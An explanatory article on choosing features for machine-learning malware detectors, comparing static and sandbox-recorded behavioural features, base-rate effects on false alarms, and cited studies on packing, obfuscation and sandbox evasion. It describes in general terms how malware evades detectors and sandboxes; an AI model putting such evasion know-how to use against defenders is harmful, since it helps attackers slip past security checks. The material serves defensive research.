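# Feature choice in learned detectors: collection cost, brittleness, and the trade-off between robustness and accuracy

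## What features are and the ways they fail

Malware is software written to do harm, for instance by encrypting a victim's files and demanding money for the key. Antivirus programs have long recognised it by signatures, which are short runs of bytes peculiar to a known sample. An analyst picks out the signature, and the program then blocks any file that contains it. Signatures do badly on new malware, and there is a lot of it. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) cites one vendor's count of 4.5 million new malicious files blocked every day in 2025.

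Security companies use learned detectors, which are statistical models trained on a large collection of files already labelled malicious or benign. A detector classifies files outside that collection by their features, which are measured properties of the input, such as a file's size or the number of other files it deletes when it runs. Detectors of the same design classify network connections and requests to online services, but the evidence on choosing features is richest for malware.

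### One file, from arrival to verdict

On 24 October 2017, a Windows user in St Petersburg downloaded FlashUtil.exe, a file posing as an update to the Flash media player. It was new ransomware, soon known as Bad Rabbit. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes how the company's antivirus system handled the file. The program on the user's computer scanned it, rated it suspicious and sent a short description of it to a cloud service. Models there that used such descriptions also indicated malware, but too weakly to justify a block. The service then requested the file itself, and the user's computer kept it locked in the meantime. Within seconds, a neural network processed the upload and estimated an 81.6% probability that it was malware. By default, the service blocked files only at 90% or more, so the computer unlocked the file and the ransomware ran.

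Meanwhile the service ran its own copy in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what suspect programs do. A network that combined the recorded behaviour with the properties of the file raised the probability to 90.7%, just over the threshold for blocking. The service blocked the ransomware when a tenth customer downloaded it, 14 minutes after the first, but nine customers had already run it.

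A detector is a function *f* that takes the features *x* of a file and returns a score *f(x)*. The operator picks a threshold τ, and the verdict is "malicious" when *f(x)* ≥ τ. A threshold of 80% would have saved the first victim, but it would also have blocked more legitimate programs. Microsoft offers such settings to organisations that will accept the extra false alarms. Using more features also led to the right verdict by raising the score nine points, but this happened too late to protect nine people.

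### Where features come from

Static features are extracted from a program's file without running the program. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark of 3.2 million files, represents each Windows program as a list of 2,568 numbers. Some count how often each byte value occurs. Others encode the functions that the program imports from the operating system, or the gap between its signing certificate's date and its compilation date. Malicious files are often malformed, so 88 of the numbers record errors and warnings from the software that parses the file.

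Behavioural features come from running the program. They include the processes it starts, the files it creates or deletes, and the changes it makes to the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. A trace is the record of what a program did in one run. It can come from a sandbox or from an endpoint (a real user's computer).

Network features describe traffic, such as the address at the far end of a connection, the domain name a machine looked up, and the amount and timing of the data. They overlap with behavioural features, since a sandbox trace usually lists the servers a program contacted. But network features are measured from the network, so a sensor can observe machines that have no monitoring software installed. Products combine all these sources. For example, Microsoft's documentation lists the data its antivirus program may send to the cloud, including a file's size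 and signer, the system calls it made and the addresses it connected to.

### Counting the mistakes

A detector can miss a malicious file (a false negative) or flag a benign one (a false positive). The table below shows one imaginary detector's results on two collections of files. The left-hand mix, one malicious file to a hundred benign, follows a cautionary example in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020).

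| | 100 malicious, 10,000 benign | 10,000 malicious, 10,000 benign |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, flagged (TP) | 99 | 9,900 |
| Malicious, missed (FN) | 1 | 100 |
| Benign, flagged (FP) | 100 | 100 |
| Benign, passed (TN) | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| True-positive rate (TPR), or recall: TP / (TP + FN) | 99% | 99% |
| False-positive rate (FPR): FP / (FP + TN) | 1% | 1% |
| Precision: TP / (TP + FP) | 49.7% | 99% |
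| F1 score: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.66 | 0.99 |

*Echelon* (2021) points out that the mix of files does not affect TPR or FPR, because each is computed within a single class. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, depends heavily on the mix, and low precision also lowers the F1 score. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is nearly useless in the left-hand column, because the detector gets 9,999 of 10,100 files right while a detector that never flagged anything would get 10,000.

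Files on real computers are even further from an even split between malicious and harmless than those in the left-hand column. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022) examined one month of reports from tens of millions of Windows devices. The devices held 686.5 million different files, and the antivirus engine flagged 1.9 million of them as malicious, about 0.3%. The true share is somewhat higher if the engine missed some. A false positive rate (FPR) of 1% on the remaining files would produce 6.8 million false alarms in a month, more than three for every file the engine flagged. Researchers often take their files from VirusTotal, a website that scans submitted files with about 70 antivirus engines, where roughly half of the submissions are malicious. The EMBER2024 training and test sets contain equal numbers of malicious and harmless files.

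If π is the share of malicious files among all files, known as the base rate, then

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

When π, the share of files that are malicious, is tiny, false alarms far outnumber real catches unless the FPR is tiny too. The baseline detector of Joyce and colleagues reaches a TPR of 94.48% at an FPR of 1%. *An Analysis of Malware Trends in Enterprise Networks* (Acar, Lu and colleagues, 2019) covers files collected from two companies over about a year. If the detector kept its rates at both companies, staff at the one where 0.582% of files were malicious would face fewer than two false alarms for each real catch, which is tolerable. At the other company, where the share was 0.008%, they would face about 139, which would make the detector worthless there.

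Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the same arithmetic to computer network intrusions. He imagined a small site that logs a million records a day, of which 20 belong to real intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need an FPR of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. With an FPR of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be genuine. He concluded that the FPR limits the usefulness of such a system far more than the detection rate does, because people who receive mostly false alarms learn to ignore them all.

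Product developers work to similar limits. They want an FPR of at most 0.1%, and preferably 0.001% or less, according to *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, 2021). Such low rates are hard to measure because, at 0.001%, the 303,000 benign test files in EMBER2024 would produce only about three false alarms. An operator also has to choose the threshold before knowing which files are malicious. Nguyen and colleagues found that earlier malware studies had chosen it using the test labels, or had not explained their method. They instead set the threshold on separate validation files, and showed that setting it on the test data could misstate the TPR by 35% or more in relative terms.

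### Missing, shifted and altered features

A feature is missing when the detector has no value for it. Many malware authors pack their programs, meaning they compress or encrypt the main code and attach a small routine that restores it at run time. *Delphi Scanner* (2026) describes a static detector that relies on imported functions. In a packed file it finds only the imports of the unpacking routine, and its recall was about five percentage points lower on packed programs than on unpacked ones. Behavioural features go missing more often. In an existing benchmark of 134,435 programs, Saul and colleagues found usable sandbox reports for 87% of the malicious files but only 53% of the benign ones. A model that received "no report" as an input could therefore learn to treat it as a sign that a program is benign, even though it reflects little more than which reports sandbox companies choose to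 share.

A feature's value can be present and correct but no longer indicate the same label. Much malware checks whether it is in a sandbox and stops if it is, which leaves a very short trace. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, found that models trained on sandbox traces learn to treat short traces as evidence of malware. On users' computers, this connection disappears. Trace length is a spurious feature here because it predicts the label only as a result of how the training data was collected. The passage of time has a similar effect, called concept drift, as new programs and malware families replace those in the training set.

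A feature can also fail because an attacker changes it on purpose. In evasion, the attacker alters a malicious input so that the detector misses it but it still does its harm. For example, adding unused code to a program changes its size and byte counts without changing what it does. Van Liebergen and colleagues note that some malware developers upload drafts to VirusTotal and revise them until no engine flags them. Retraining on recent files can catch up with ordinary drift, which isn't aimed at the detector, but an attacker with this feedback can revise the file again to evade the retrained model.

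The categories overlap. Packing, for example, is a deliberate alteration that leaves features missing. The distinction is still useful because a detector can detect an empty field and use other evidence, while a shifted or falsified value looks like any other number.

### Cost and brittleness are separate properties

A hard-to-collect feature is slow, costly or often unavailable at the place where the detector must decide. A brittle feature is one whose link to the correct label breaks under small changes, whether ordinary or deliberate. The hash of a file, a short fingerprint computed from its bytes, is very easy to collect but brittle, because recompiling the program changes it. The technique malware uses to restart itself whenever the computer restarts is hard to collect but less brittle. Observing it usually means running the program, which Saul and colleagues report takes five minutes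 or more in a sandbox for some files. But inventing a new technique takes an attacker far more work than recompiling.

These examples sit near opposite ends of a ranking that security analysts call the Pyramid of Pain. *Indicators of Compromise* (2023), from the internet standards body IETF, ranks evidence of an attack from most to least fragile: hashes, IP addresses, domain names, other remnants on machines and networks, the attacker's tools, and general techniques. *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1*, from Sqrrl, the security company where the pyramid's inventor David Bianco worked, also reads the pyramid as a ranking of how hard the evidence is for defenders to collect and use. Evidence higher in the pyramid is both harder to collect and more durable, but a feature that is hard to collect can still be unreliable. Obtaining trace length, for example, requires a sandbox run, yet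 it misleads the detector as soon as the detector moves to a user's computer.

### What an ordinary test leaves out

Researchers commonly test a detector on samples from their collection that they held back from training. If they choose these samples at random, the same features are missing for the same reasons and about as often as in the training data, and any spurious feature predicts the label equally well. Attackers have also had no chance to respond to the detector. A high score therefore shows that the model works on that collection, but it may not have learned to recognise malware in general.

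When Arp and colleagues took benign Android apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese app stores, one well-known detector design reached a recall of 96%. When the malicious apps also came from Google's store, recall was 85%, though accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. The web address of Google's store was among the features that counted most strongly towards "benign", so the model had partly learned where an app came from. Arp and colleagues also reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least some problem with unrepresentative data in 90% of them.

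Testing on data chosen to differ from the training data can expose these failures. Joyce and colleagues test on files from weeks after the training period, and they add a set of 6,315 malicious files that every VirusTotal engine initially missed. Their baseline ranks a random malicious file below a random benign one about 0.3% of the time on the ordinary test and 4.6% of the time when the malicious files come from the added set.

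### The common belief about code and behaviour

Many people who build detectors believe that attackers can easily disguise a program's code but not its behaviour. Saul and colleagues state that packing, encryption and similar tricks change static features without affecting what the program does, while changing its behaviour risks losing the malicious effect. This is clearly at least partly true, since ransomware, for example, has to encrypt files to work.

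The evidence only partly supports the belief. A detector can use only the behaviour recorded during a particular run, and a program can act differently in a sandbox or do nothing there. Kaya and colleagues cite estimates that 40% to 80% of malware evades sandboxes, and they found that detectors trained on sandbox traces missed most of the malware on users' computers. Static features also work better than the belief implies. Saul and colleagues compared a static classifier with a set of behavioural rules and found almost the same F1 score averaged over a year of test files, 0.966 against 0.964, with the static classifier raising one-sixteenth as many false alarms. The static classifier fell behind the rules in the later months, when the files differed more from its training data and the rules' performance held steady.

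## Features read from program code without running it

Windows programs come in a format called Portable Executable (PE), and most static features follow its layout. A PE file starts with headers, which list details such as the type of processor the program needs, the size of its code and the point where execution starts. Sections follow, usually one of code and several of data, icons and other resources. In *EMBER*, Anderson and Roth (2018) released software that reads eight groups of features from a PE file, along with the features of 1.1 million files. Researchers widely adopted this feature format, and the EMBER2024 benchmark uses its third version.

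### Turning a file into numbers

Three of the eight groups describe the file's general properties, its headers and its sections. Their features include the file's size, the compilation date, each section's name and size, and the version of the linker (the tool that joins compiled pieces into a finished program). Unusual values can mean that someone altered the file after it was built.

Two more groups list the functions that the program imports from libraries and those it offers to other programs. Imports come closest to describing behaviour, since a program that opens network connections usually imports functions to do it. There are too many function names to give each its own place in the list of numbers, so Anderson and Roth use a hash function to assign every imported name to one of 1,024 bins. This keeps the list at a fixed length and gives a bin even to names that never occurred in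 training, but unrelated functions sometimes share a bin.

The remaining groups treat the file as plain bytes. The byte histogram counts how often each of the 256 possible values occurs. The string group summarises readable text, for example by counting web addresses and registry keys. EMBER2024 searches for 76 kinds of string, including Bitcoin wallet addresses. The last group uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the byte values are spread:

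H = −Σ p(b) log₂ p(b),

where p(b) is the share of bytes with value b. H is 0 if all the bytes are the same and 8 if all 256 values are equally common. The code section of one file that Anderson and Roth print as an example has an entropy of 6.4, while compressed or encrypted data come close to 8. They compute entropy over windows of 2,048 bytes and record which byte values occur at which level of entropy. An encrypted block therefore shows up even in a file whose average is ordinary.

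EMBER leaves out instruction sequences, which require a disassembler, a program that translates machine code into readable instructions. Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues used them in *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (2020). They reduced each instruction to its operation, such as "move" or "jump", and looked at runs of up to four operations. Their files contained 5.4 million different runs, of which they kept the 2,500 that gave the most information about whether a file was malicious. They also selected 13,000 six-byte sequences from the more than a billion that occurred in a sample of 1,000 files. Such sequences can capture distinctive code, but also part of an icon or a copyright notice.

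All of this takes little computing time. Anderson and Roth needed 20 hours on a 2015 laptop to convert their parsed features into numbers, which is less than a tenth of a second per file. Training a detector took three more hours. The detector caught 98.2% of malicious test files at a false positive rate of 1%, and about 93% at 0.1%. A neural network that read the raw bytes took ten days to train on two graphics cards and did slightly worse. The test was easy, because more than 40 antivirus engines had flagged each malicious file.

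Static features are also rarely missing. Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, extracted them from 780 malware families with at least 100 files each. Extraction failed for only 122 files, mostly because the disassembler returned nothing. However, the extracted values can be uninformative, as with the imports of packed programs.

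### Permissions and calls in Android apps

Android apps give a detector more to read, because each app comes with a manifest, a file that declares what the app contains and what access it requests. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014) built DREBIN, a detector light enough to run on the phone. It takes four sets of features from the manifest: the hardware the app uses, the permissions it requests, its components (such as screens and background services), and the system events it registers to receive, such as the end of start-up. It takes four more sets from the disassembled code: calls to functions that need a permission, the permissions the code actually uses, calls that often occur in malware, and network addresses.

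Comparing the permissions an app requests with its code can reveal mismatches. The app may request permission to send text messages but contain no code that sends them, or it may call a protected function without requesting the required permission.

DREBIN turns each distinct item into a feature *xᵢ* that is 1 if the app contains it and 0 otherwise. An app's score is the weighted sum *f(x)* = Σ *wᵢxᵢ*, with weights learned from 5,560 malicious and 123,453 benign apps from 2010 to 2012. The items with the largest weights in a flagged app also serve as an explanation for the user. The detector caught 94% of the malware with few false alarms.

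Permissions and calls are more clearly connected to harm than byte counts, but they describe only what is in the file. Code that an app downloads or decrypts after it starts contributes nothing to the vector. Network addresses can also be spurious features, as the address of Google's store was in the experiment described earlier.

A detector can do fairly well on Android without any of these features. The Android model that Joyce and colleagues trained for EMBER2024 uses only general file properties, bytes, entropy and strings. It ranks a random malicious app below a random benign one 1.3% of the time, or 9% of the time for malicious apps that every antivirus engine initially missed.

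### Traces of how a file was built

Many static features record how a program was made, which may have little to do with what it does. EMBER2024 adds features from the Rich header, an undocumented record of the compilers and other tools used to build a file. Malware authors often leave it in place, so it can help analysts connect versions of the same malware. But a developer who moves to a new compiler changes the Rich header, the linker version and probably many instruction sequences, even if the program behaves the same.

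An early detector from Adobe used seven measurements, including the size of the debugging data and the number of sections. Most of its benign training files were parts of Windows, and critics suspected that it had learned to separate Windows components from all other software. When Anderson and Roth ran it on their test files, it flagged 53% of the benign ones and missed 8% of the malicious ones. They note that old training data could also explain the result.

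Features also depend on the software that extracts them. The first two versions of the EMBER features require old releases of a parser called LIEF, which became increasingly awkward to install. Joyce and colleagues switched to a different parser, pefile, for the third version. Some of the new features are pefile's warnings, so an update to its checks could change the features of an unchanged file.

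### What packing hides and what it leaves

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it is harder to analyse but still does the same thing. Packing is one form, and another replaces fixed values in the code with calculations that an analysis tool cannot easily resolve. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) cites work by Moser and colleagues in which the second technique defeated both virus scanners and a static detector.

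Developers pack harmless programs too, often to prevent copying. In one security vendor's data from 2015 to 2018, about 75% of malicious files and up to 50% of benign ones were packed. To find out what a classifier learns from such files, Aghakhani and colleagues collected 50,724 Windows programs and used sandboxes and other tools to check which were malicious and which were packed. They then packed the whole collection again with nine existing packers and one of their own, which produced 341,444 more files. Their main classifier, a random forest, combined the votes of many decision trees and used 56,543 static features.

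When the benign training files were all unpacked and the malicious ones all packed, the classifier flagged 23.4% of packed benign programs, compared with 2.6% of unpacked ones. In a harsher test, the benign training files came from four packers and the malicious ones from the other five. When the researchers swapped the two groups of packers in the test files, accuracy never exceeded 12.6%, because the classifier had learned to recognise packers.

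The classifier did much better when the benign and malicious files used the same packer. Across the nine packers, it wrongly flagged between 3.5% and 9.9% of benign files and missed between 2.7% and 8.9% of malicious ones. Packers evidently preserve some useful information. UPX, for example, keeps one imported function from each library that the original program used, and most packers keep the headers of files stored among a program's resources.

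What remains after packing differs from packer to packer. Malicious files had more initialised data (data with values already set in the file) than benign files with some packers, less with others, and about the same amount with UPX. A rule learned from one packer can therefore be useless or backwards for another. When Aghakhani and colleagues left one packer out of training and tested on it, the false positive rate was 83% for kkrunchy, 47% for PECompact, 44% for tElock, and between 5% and 17% for the other six. A classifier trained on all nine missed about 42% of the packed malware in the original collection, where many files probably had custom packers.

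The researchers wrote their own packer, which encrypted the entire original program. The classifier still reached 73% accuracy on the packed programs, but only because it could use file size and entropy, and benign programs in the collection happened to be larger. Without those two features, and with the other features selected from balanced data, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance.

Commercial products had similar trouble. In February 2019, the researchers submitted packed programs to six VirusTotal engines that, according to their makers or VirusTotal, used machine learning on static features alone. The engines flagged 67% to 92% of the benign programs, depending on the engine and the packer. Such errors can also get into training data. EMBER2024 labels a file malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products flag it, so a harmless packed program could be mislabeled as malware.

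Dambra and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. Across 670 malware families, they found no correlation between the share of a family's files that were packed and a static classifier's accuracy on that family. The correlation coefficient was 0.015 for detecting malware and 0.0001 for identifying its family. But they split their files at random, so common packers would have appeared in both the training and test data, much as in the single-packer experiments. Their tools recognized only known packers, which they found in 22% of the files, and would have counted some custom-packed malware as unpacked. The comparison also covered only malicious families, so it did not measure false alarms on packed benign programs.

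The two studies are compatible. Packing malware with a familiar tool does not necessarily hide it from a static classifier, but using a new packer can, and the classifier may treat harmless packed programs as malicious. Dambra and colleagues also found that instruction sequences made up 23% of their classifier's total feature importance on unpacked files but 8% on packed files, while the share of raw byte sequences rose from 49% to 62%.

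### Moving a detector to another collection

In *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026), Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues at the Polytechnic of Porto tested how well static detectors transfer between public datasets. They trained several kinds of decision-tree model on the 2018 edition of EMBER and on BODMAS, a collection from 2019 and 2020, using the 384 most useful of EMBER's 2,381 features. The table gives the results of the model that did best on held-out files from the training collections.

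| Test files | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out EMBER and BODMAS files | 97.5% | 91.3% |
| TRITIUM: files from ordinary circulation, 2022 | 96.3% | 81.1% |
| INFERNO: malware made with security testers' tools | 86.5% | 81.9% |
| SOREL-20M: a large collection from 2017 to 2019 | 35.5% | 14.8% |
| ERMDS: deliberately obfuscated files, 2022 | 9.4% | 3.0% |

On the obfuscated files, the detector ranked a random malicious file above a random benign one only 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Its F1 score on the same files was 84%, so researchers who reported only F1 would have missed the drop in performance.

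The drop on SOREL-20M is harder to explain. Age cannot be the main reason, because those files overlap in date with the training data and the detector did well on TRITIUM's much newer files. The features are also informative, since earlier detectors trained on SOREL-20M caught more than 90% of its malware at an FPR of 0.1%. The choice of model accounts for part of the drop, since another type of tree model caught 54.6% at an FPR of 1%. The rest could come from differences in the files, in their labels or in how each dataset's creators extracted the features, but the experiment does not separate these.

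Training on obfuscated files did not solve the problem. When Vieira and colleagues added ERMDS to the training data, the same type of model still detected 96.9% of malware in its held-out test at an FPR of 1%, but its TPR on SOREL-20M fell from 35.5% to 6.0%. They attribute this drop to a mismatch between the obfuscated files and the other collections. Obfuscation spreads out the feature values within each class, which narrows the gap between malicious and benign files.

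## Features recorded by running a program: cost and missing data

A packed program still has to unpack itself to run, and a sandbox can record what it does once unpacked. The recording takes minutes rather than a fraction of a second, and it often lacks the behaviour that matters.

### One program in a sandbox

In *Does Every Second Count?*, Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues (2021) ran 3,911 files from Blackmoon, a family of banking malware, in their sandbox. The files were part of a collection of 100,000 Windows programs from VirusTotal.

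A run starts with a clean machine, usually a saved copy of Windows. It may run in an emulator (software that imitates a whole computer), in a virtual machine that uses part of a real computer's hardware, or directly on a physical computer. Physical computers give malware the fewest signs that it is being analysed, but Alrawi, Yong Wong and colleagues reviewed 84 papers that used sandboxes in *SoK* and found that few researchers choose them. The machine also limits what can run. The sandbox that Dambra and colleagues built could not handle 64-bit programs or shared libraries, which made up about 12% of the malicious Windows files arriving at VirusTotal.

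The sandbox then launches the program, and many programs fail because the machine lacks a library or setting they need. Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (*Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, 2021) tried to run 183,340 files. About 85% of the malicious files started, but only 50% of the benign ones did. Ordinary applications usually come with an installer that puts their libraries in place, but the researchers ran only the program file, as sandbox operators generally do. As with the missing sandbox reports described earlier, a detector could wrongly treat an empty trace as a sign of a harmless program.

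Once the program is running, monitoring software logs its calls, meaning its requests to Windows to open a file, start a process or send data. A monitor inside the machine gets more detailed information than one outside, but malware can find it more easily. An inside monitor can also miss some of the program's activity. The malware Blackmoon, for example, tries to insert its code into other running programs, but the monitor that Küchler and colleagues used followed only the original process and its descendants. About 2% of all their samples put code somewhere the monitor did not cover.

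Blackmoon's traces were short for another reason. Each sample looks for particular programs to attack and exits if none of them is running. None was running when the traces were recorded, so they contain the search but no attack. Other malware needs input from a user. Of the malicious programs still running after 15 minutes, about a fifth used a graphical interface to get such input, and the researchers consider this an undercount.

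In the same collection, 14% of the malicious files called a Windows function that pauses a program. Most paused for less than a minute in total, but 2.3% of all the malicious files paused for more than ten minutes. A sandbox can skip the pause and move its clock forward to match. Küchler and colleagues ran their own test program in 32 sandboxes, and only 4 did this.

A program may also need instructions from a control server. If the server has gone offline, the trace records an attempt to connect and perhaps little else. Küchler and colleagues therefore ran each malicious file on the day it first appeared on VirusTotal. In the collection that Dambra and colleagues used, 38% of the malware was more than a year old.

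The sandbox stops the program at the time limit and saves the log, which other software turns into numbers. Dambra and colleagues extracted 90,001 behavioural features. Nearly all record whether the program used a file or process with one particular name. The rest include counts, such as the number of files deleted, and measures of how random the names look. Some values are missing even when the run succeeds, because a program that touches no files has no file names to measure. The researchers filled these gaps with a placeholder outside the feature's normal range.

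The operator has some control over how much data is missing. Alrawi and colleagues ran 1,471 malware samples in two sandboxes, one of which followed guidelines they had drawn from the literature, such as adding documents and browsing activity to make the machine look used. The better-configured sandbox recorded between 1.6 and 11.3 times as much activity, and a classifier that identified malware families from the recordings improved by about 25%. Some runs still failed in both sandboxes.

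The share of runs that show little or no activity varies widely between studies. Küchler and colleagues discarded about a tenth of their files, both malicious and benign, because they showed too little activity. Alrawi and colleagues cite an experiment on 1.6 million samples in which as many as 62% showed none.

### How common sandbox evasion is

Maffia and colleagues surveyed earlier work and found estimates of the share of malware that uses evasion techniques ranging from 0.03% to 81%. The lowest figure covers only tricks aimed at one sandbox, and the highest covers checks for virtual machines in a set of 883 samples.

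Maffia and colleagues built a tool that recognises 53 publicly documented evasion techniques. Malware that detects the tool may quit before running its other checks, so the tool returns false answers to checks that would expose it. For example, it reports four processors to a program that treats a single processor as a sign of a sandbox. The researchers ran malware first seen between 2016 and 2020. Among the files that started, the share using at least one technique rose from 32.0% in the first year to 40.4% in the last. The share was 42.1% in a separate collection of 697 malware families and 8.4% among benign programs.

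These figures depend heavily on what counts as evasion. The four most common checks, which include reading the mouse position and the time since the computer last restarted, also have everyday uses. About 92% of the programs that made these checks behaved the same when the researchers withdrew the false answers, so the researchers left all four out of the count. Including them would have raised the share above half, since one alone appeared in more than 55% of the samples.

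A program can check for analysis tools without evading the sandbox. The most common category of check looks for debuggers, which human analysts use to step through code. The tool recognised 21 debugger checks but had to give a false answer to only one, because most of the others could not detect it. Some of the 40% would therefore run normally in an automated sandbox. Similarly, the range of 40% to 80% that Kaya and colleagues cite is, according to Dambra and colleagues, the share of malware that uses at least one evasive technique, whether or not the technique works. The 40% may also miss some evasive programs, because it omits undocumented techniques and files that never started.

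When a malware program's evasion check works, most of its useful behavior is missing from the trace. Maffia and colleagues looked at calls with outside effects, such as writing a file or opening a network connection. In 73% of the malware, about 10% of these calls came before the first evasive technique and 77% came after the last.

Checks for virtual machines became less common over the five years. The researchers suggest that this is because companies now run many of their servers on virtual machines, so malware that does not run there misses valuable targets.

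### How long a run has to last

Maffia and colleagues fitted 150 virtual machines onto one server with 96 processor cores and ran each file for up to five minutes. If every run took the full five minutes, the server could process 43,200 files a day. The vendor that blocked 4.5 million new malicious files a day in 2025 would need about 104 such servers for those files alone, or 42 if it cut the limit to two minutes. The commercial sandboxes that Küchler and colleagues probed stopped after 30 seconds to four minutes.

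Küchler and colleagues ran programs for up to 15 minutes to find out what a short time limit misses, recording both the calls the programs made and the code they executed. More than half of the malware that ran properly finished within a minute, and 81% finished within ten. The programs that ran longer kept making calls at a steady rate, but mostly from code that had already run, much as ransomware repeats the same steps for each file it encrypts. The first two minutes covered 98% of the distinct blocks of malware code that ran in 15 minutes. Even the longest-running programs had executed more than 90% of their blocks after one minute.

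They also tested whether later calls help a detector, using 6,000 malicious and 1,500 benign programs that ran for at least five minutes. A classifier given only the first minute ranked a random malicious program above a random benign one 96.8% of the time. The figure was 96.5% with the first five minutes and 96.6% with the first ten. Calls from the second minute alone gave 91.0%. They recommend a limit of two minutes, adjusted for the speed of the sandbox. Their emulator slowed programs by a factor of 1.4 to 3.7, so two minutes in it correspond to roughly 30 to 90 seconds in an ordinary virtual machine.

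A two-minute trace is still a small sample of what a program can do. One run typically executed 10% to 40% of a program's code, however long it lasted. Some network features also take longer to appear. Küchler and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Rossow and colleagues in which malware ran for an hour, and only 23.6% of the remote addresses it contacted appeared in the first five minutes.

*The rhythm of execution* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied what analysts can learn from running a program, using a public catalogue of attackers' techniques to classify the behaviour. It estimated a 9.2% chance of learning anything new after three minutes and 7.4% after five. A press release about the study, HEP Journals' *Optimizing Sandbox Execution Time to Improve Cyber Threat Intelligence Collection* (2026), gives a 5.6% chance after ten minutes and recommends limiting runs to three to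 five minutes.

That is sensible for bulk processing, but the chance falls slowly enough that a longer run may be worthwhile for a file that already looks important. AMTSO, an industry body that sets standards for testing security products, similarly separates fast triage from comprehensive analysis in its *Sandbox Evaluation Framework* (2026). Comprehensive analysis allows extra time for malware that delays its activity.

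### Static and behavioural features on the same files

Dambra and colleagues compared the two kinds of feature directly. They searched 44 million VirusTotal reports for malware families with at least 100 usable files, and ended up with 670 families and 67,000 files. They took 16,611 benign programs from Chocolatey, a community-run software collection. Their sandbox used the counter-evasion tool from Maffia and colleagues and ran each file for up to five minutes. They kept only malware that made at least 50 calls.

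They then trained random forests to separate malicious from benign files, using equal numbers of each. They report precision and recall, from which the false positive rates in the table are calculated.

| Features | TPR | FPR | F1 score | Families classified perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 95.7% | 4.4% | 0.957 | 36% |
| Behavioural | 89.2% | 3.5% | 0.926 | 69% |
| Combined | 93.4% | 3.6% | 0.948 | 67% |

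The behavioural classifier had the lowest F1 score but classified almost twice as many families perfectly as the static one, because its misses were concentrated in fewer families. It missed 10.8% of the files overall, all of them in 31% of the families. Since each family supplied about the same number of files, it missed about a third of the files in those families. The static classifier missed files in 64% of the families, at an average of about 7% of the files in each.

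Behavioural features had a higher true positive rate than static features for viruses, adware and fake security software, and a lower one for the other ten types of malware. Behavioural features can help with viruses because a virus attaches itself to harmless programs. Two files with the same virus may have little else in common, but both run the virus's code.

The combined features did worse than static features alone. Dambra and colleagues suggest that the extra features added noise, which is plausible given how many of them refer to a single file name. Combining the features did help slightly with the separate task of naming a file's family, where the F1 score was 0.848 for static features, 0.704 for behavioural features and 0.865 for both. All three detectors in the table had false positive rates far above the 0.1% that product developers want, and their ranking could change at a stricter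 threshold.

The results were different for unfamiliar malware. On 18,000 files from 1,500 families that were absent from the training data, the behavioural classifier caught 89.8%, the static one 81.5% and the combined one 90.8%. On another 16,500 files, to which antivirus engines had given only generic names, the static classifier did better than the behavioural one, catching 94.3% against 80.5%, and the combined one caught 98.5%. Neither collection contained benign files, so these figures don't measure false alarms. The researchers conclude that static features are enough to recognise known families, but that a combination is probably better for deciding whether a file is malicious.

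The main objection to the comparison is that the malware was easy to detect. At least 20 antivirus engines already flagged more than 93% of the 67,000 malicious files, and every file in the two additional collections. A security product would normally block such files with a signature or a static model, and would need behavioural features only for the rest. When Kaya and colleagues adjusted their test data to resemble those remaining files, the TPR of detectors trained on sandbox traces fell from about 95% to about 60% at an FPR of 1%. This drop does not include the further loss from moving the detectors to users' computers.

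Static features probably work better on easy files, since antivirus engines also rely on them and a file that many engines flag is likely to have familiar ones. But Kaya and colleagues found that behavioural detectors also do worse on hard files. They could not test static detectors on the same files, because they had the traces but not most of the programs, so it is still unknown which kind of feature does better on hard files.

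### What missing behaviour does to accuracy

Even among malware that ran, many traces were incomplete. Dambra and colleagues calculated the share of files in each family that lacked values for the file, registry, service and process features. This share averaged 77% in 54% of the families.

There is little evidence that these gaps caused the behavioural classifier's misses, because the correlation between a family's missing-feature rate and the share of its malware detected was only −0.1, which is not statistically significant. The correlation was −0.43 for naming the family, and the ten families that were hardest to name from behaviour all had missing-feature rates above 65%. An incomplete trace can evidently be enough to detect malware but not to name its family. Many families change the same registry settings, for example to restart with the computer or to turn off Windows security features.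 In the combined classifier, registry features were the second most important group for detecting malware but only the tenth for naming its family.

Missing behaviour may still be harmful despite the weak correlation for detection. The researchers had already removed the malware that did almost nothing in the sandbox, so the behavioural classifier's TPR of 89.2% applies only to malware that produced a usable trace.

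A made-up example shows how much the removed files could matter. Suppose a detector relies on one behavioural feature, and catches 97% of malware when the feature is present but 40% when it is absent. If the feature is available for a share *a* of malicious files, then

TPR = 0.97*a* + 0.40(1 − *a*) = 0.40 + 0.57*a*.

When the feature is available for 60% of files, the behavioural detector catches 74% of malware. It would need the feature for about 93% of files (0.53 / 0.57) to match a static detector that always catches 93% of malware. Real sandboxes may not reach that availability. If the feature were missing only for the tenth of files that Küchler and colleagues discarded, the behavioural detector would catch 91.3%. If it were missing for 62%, as in the worst result that Alrawi and colleagues cite, the detector would catch 61.7%.

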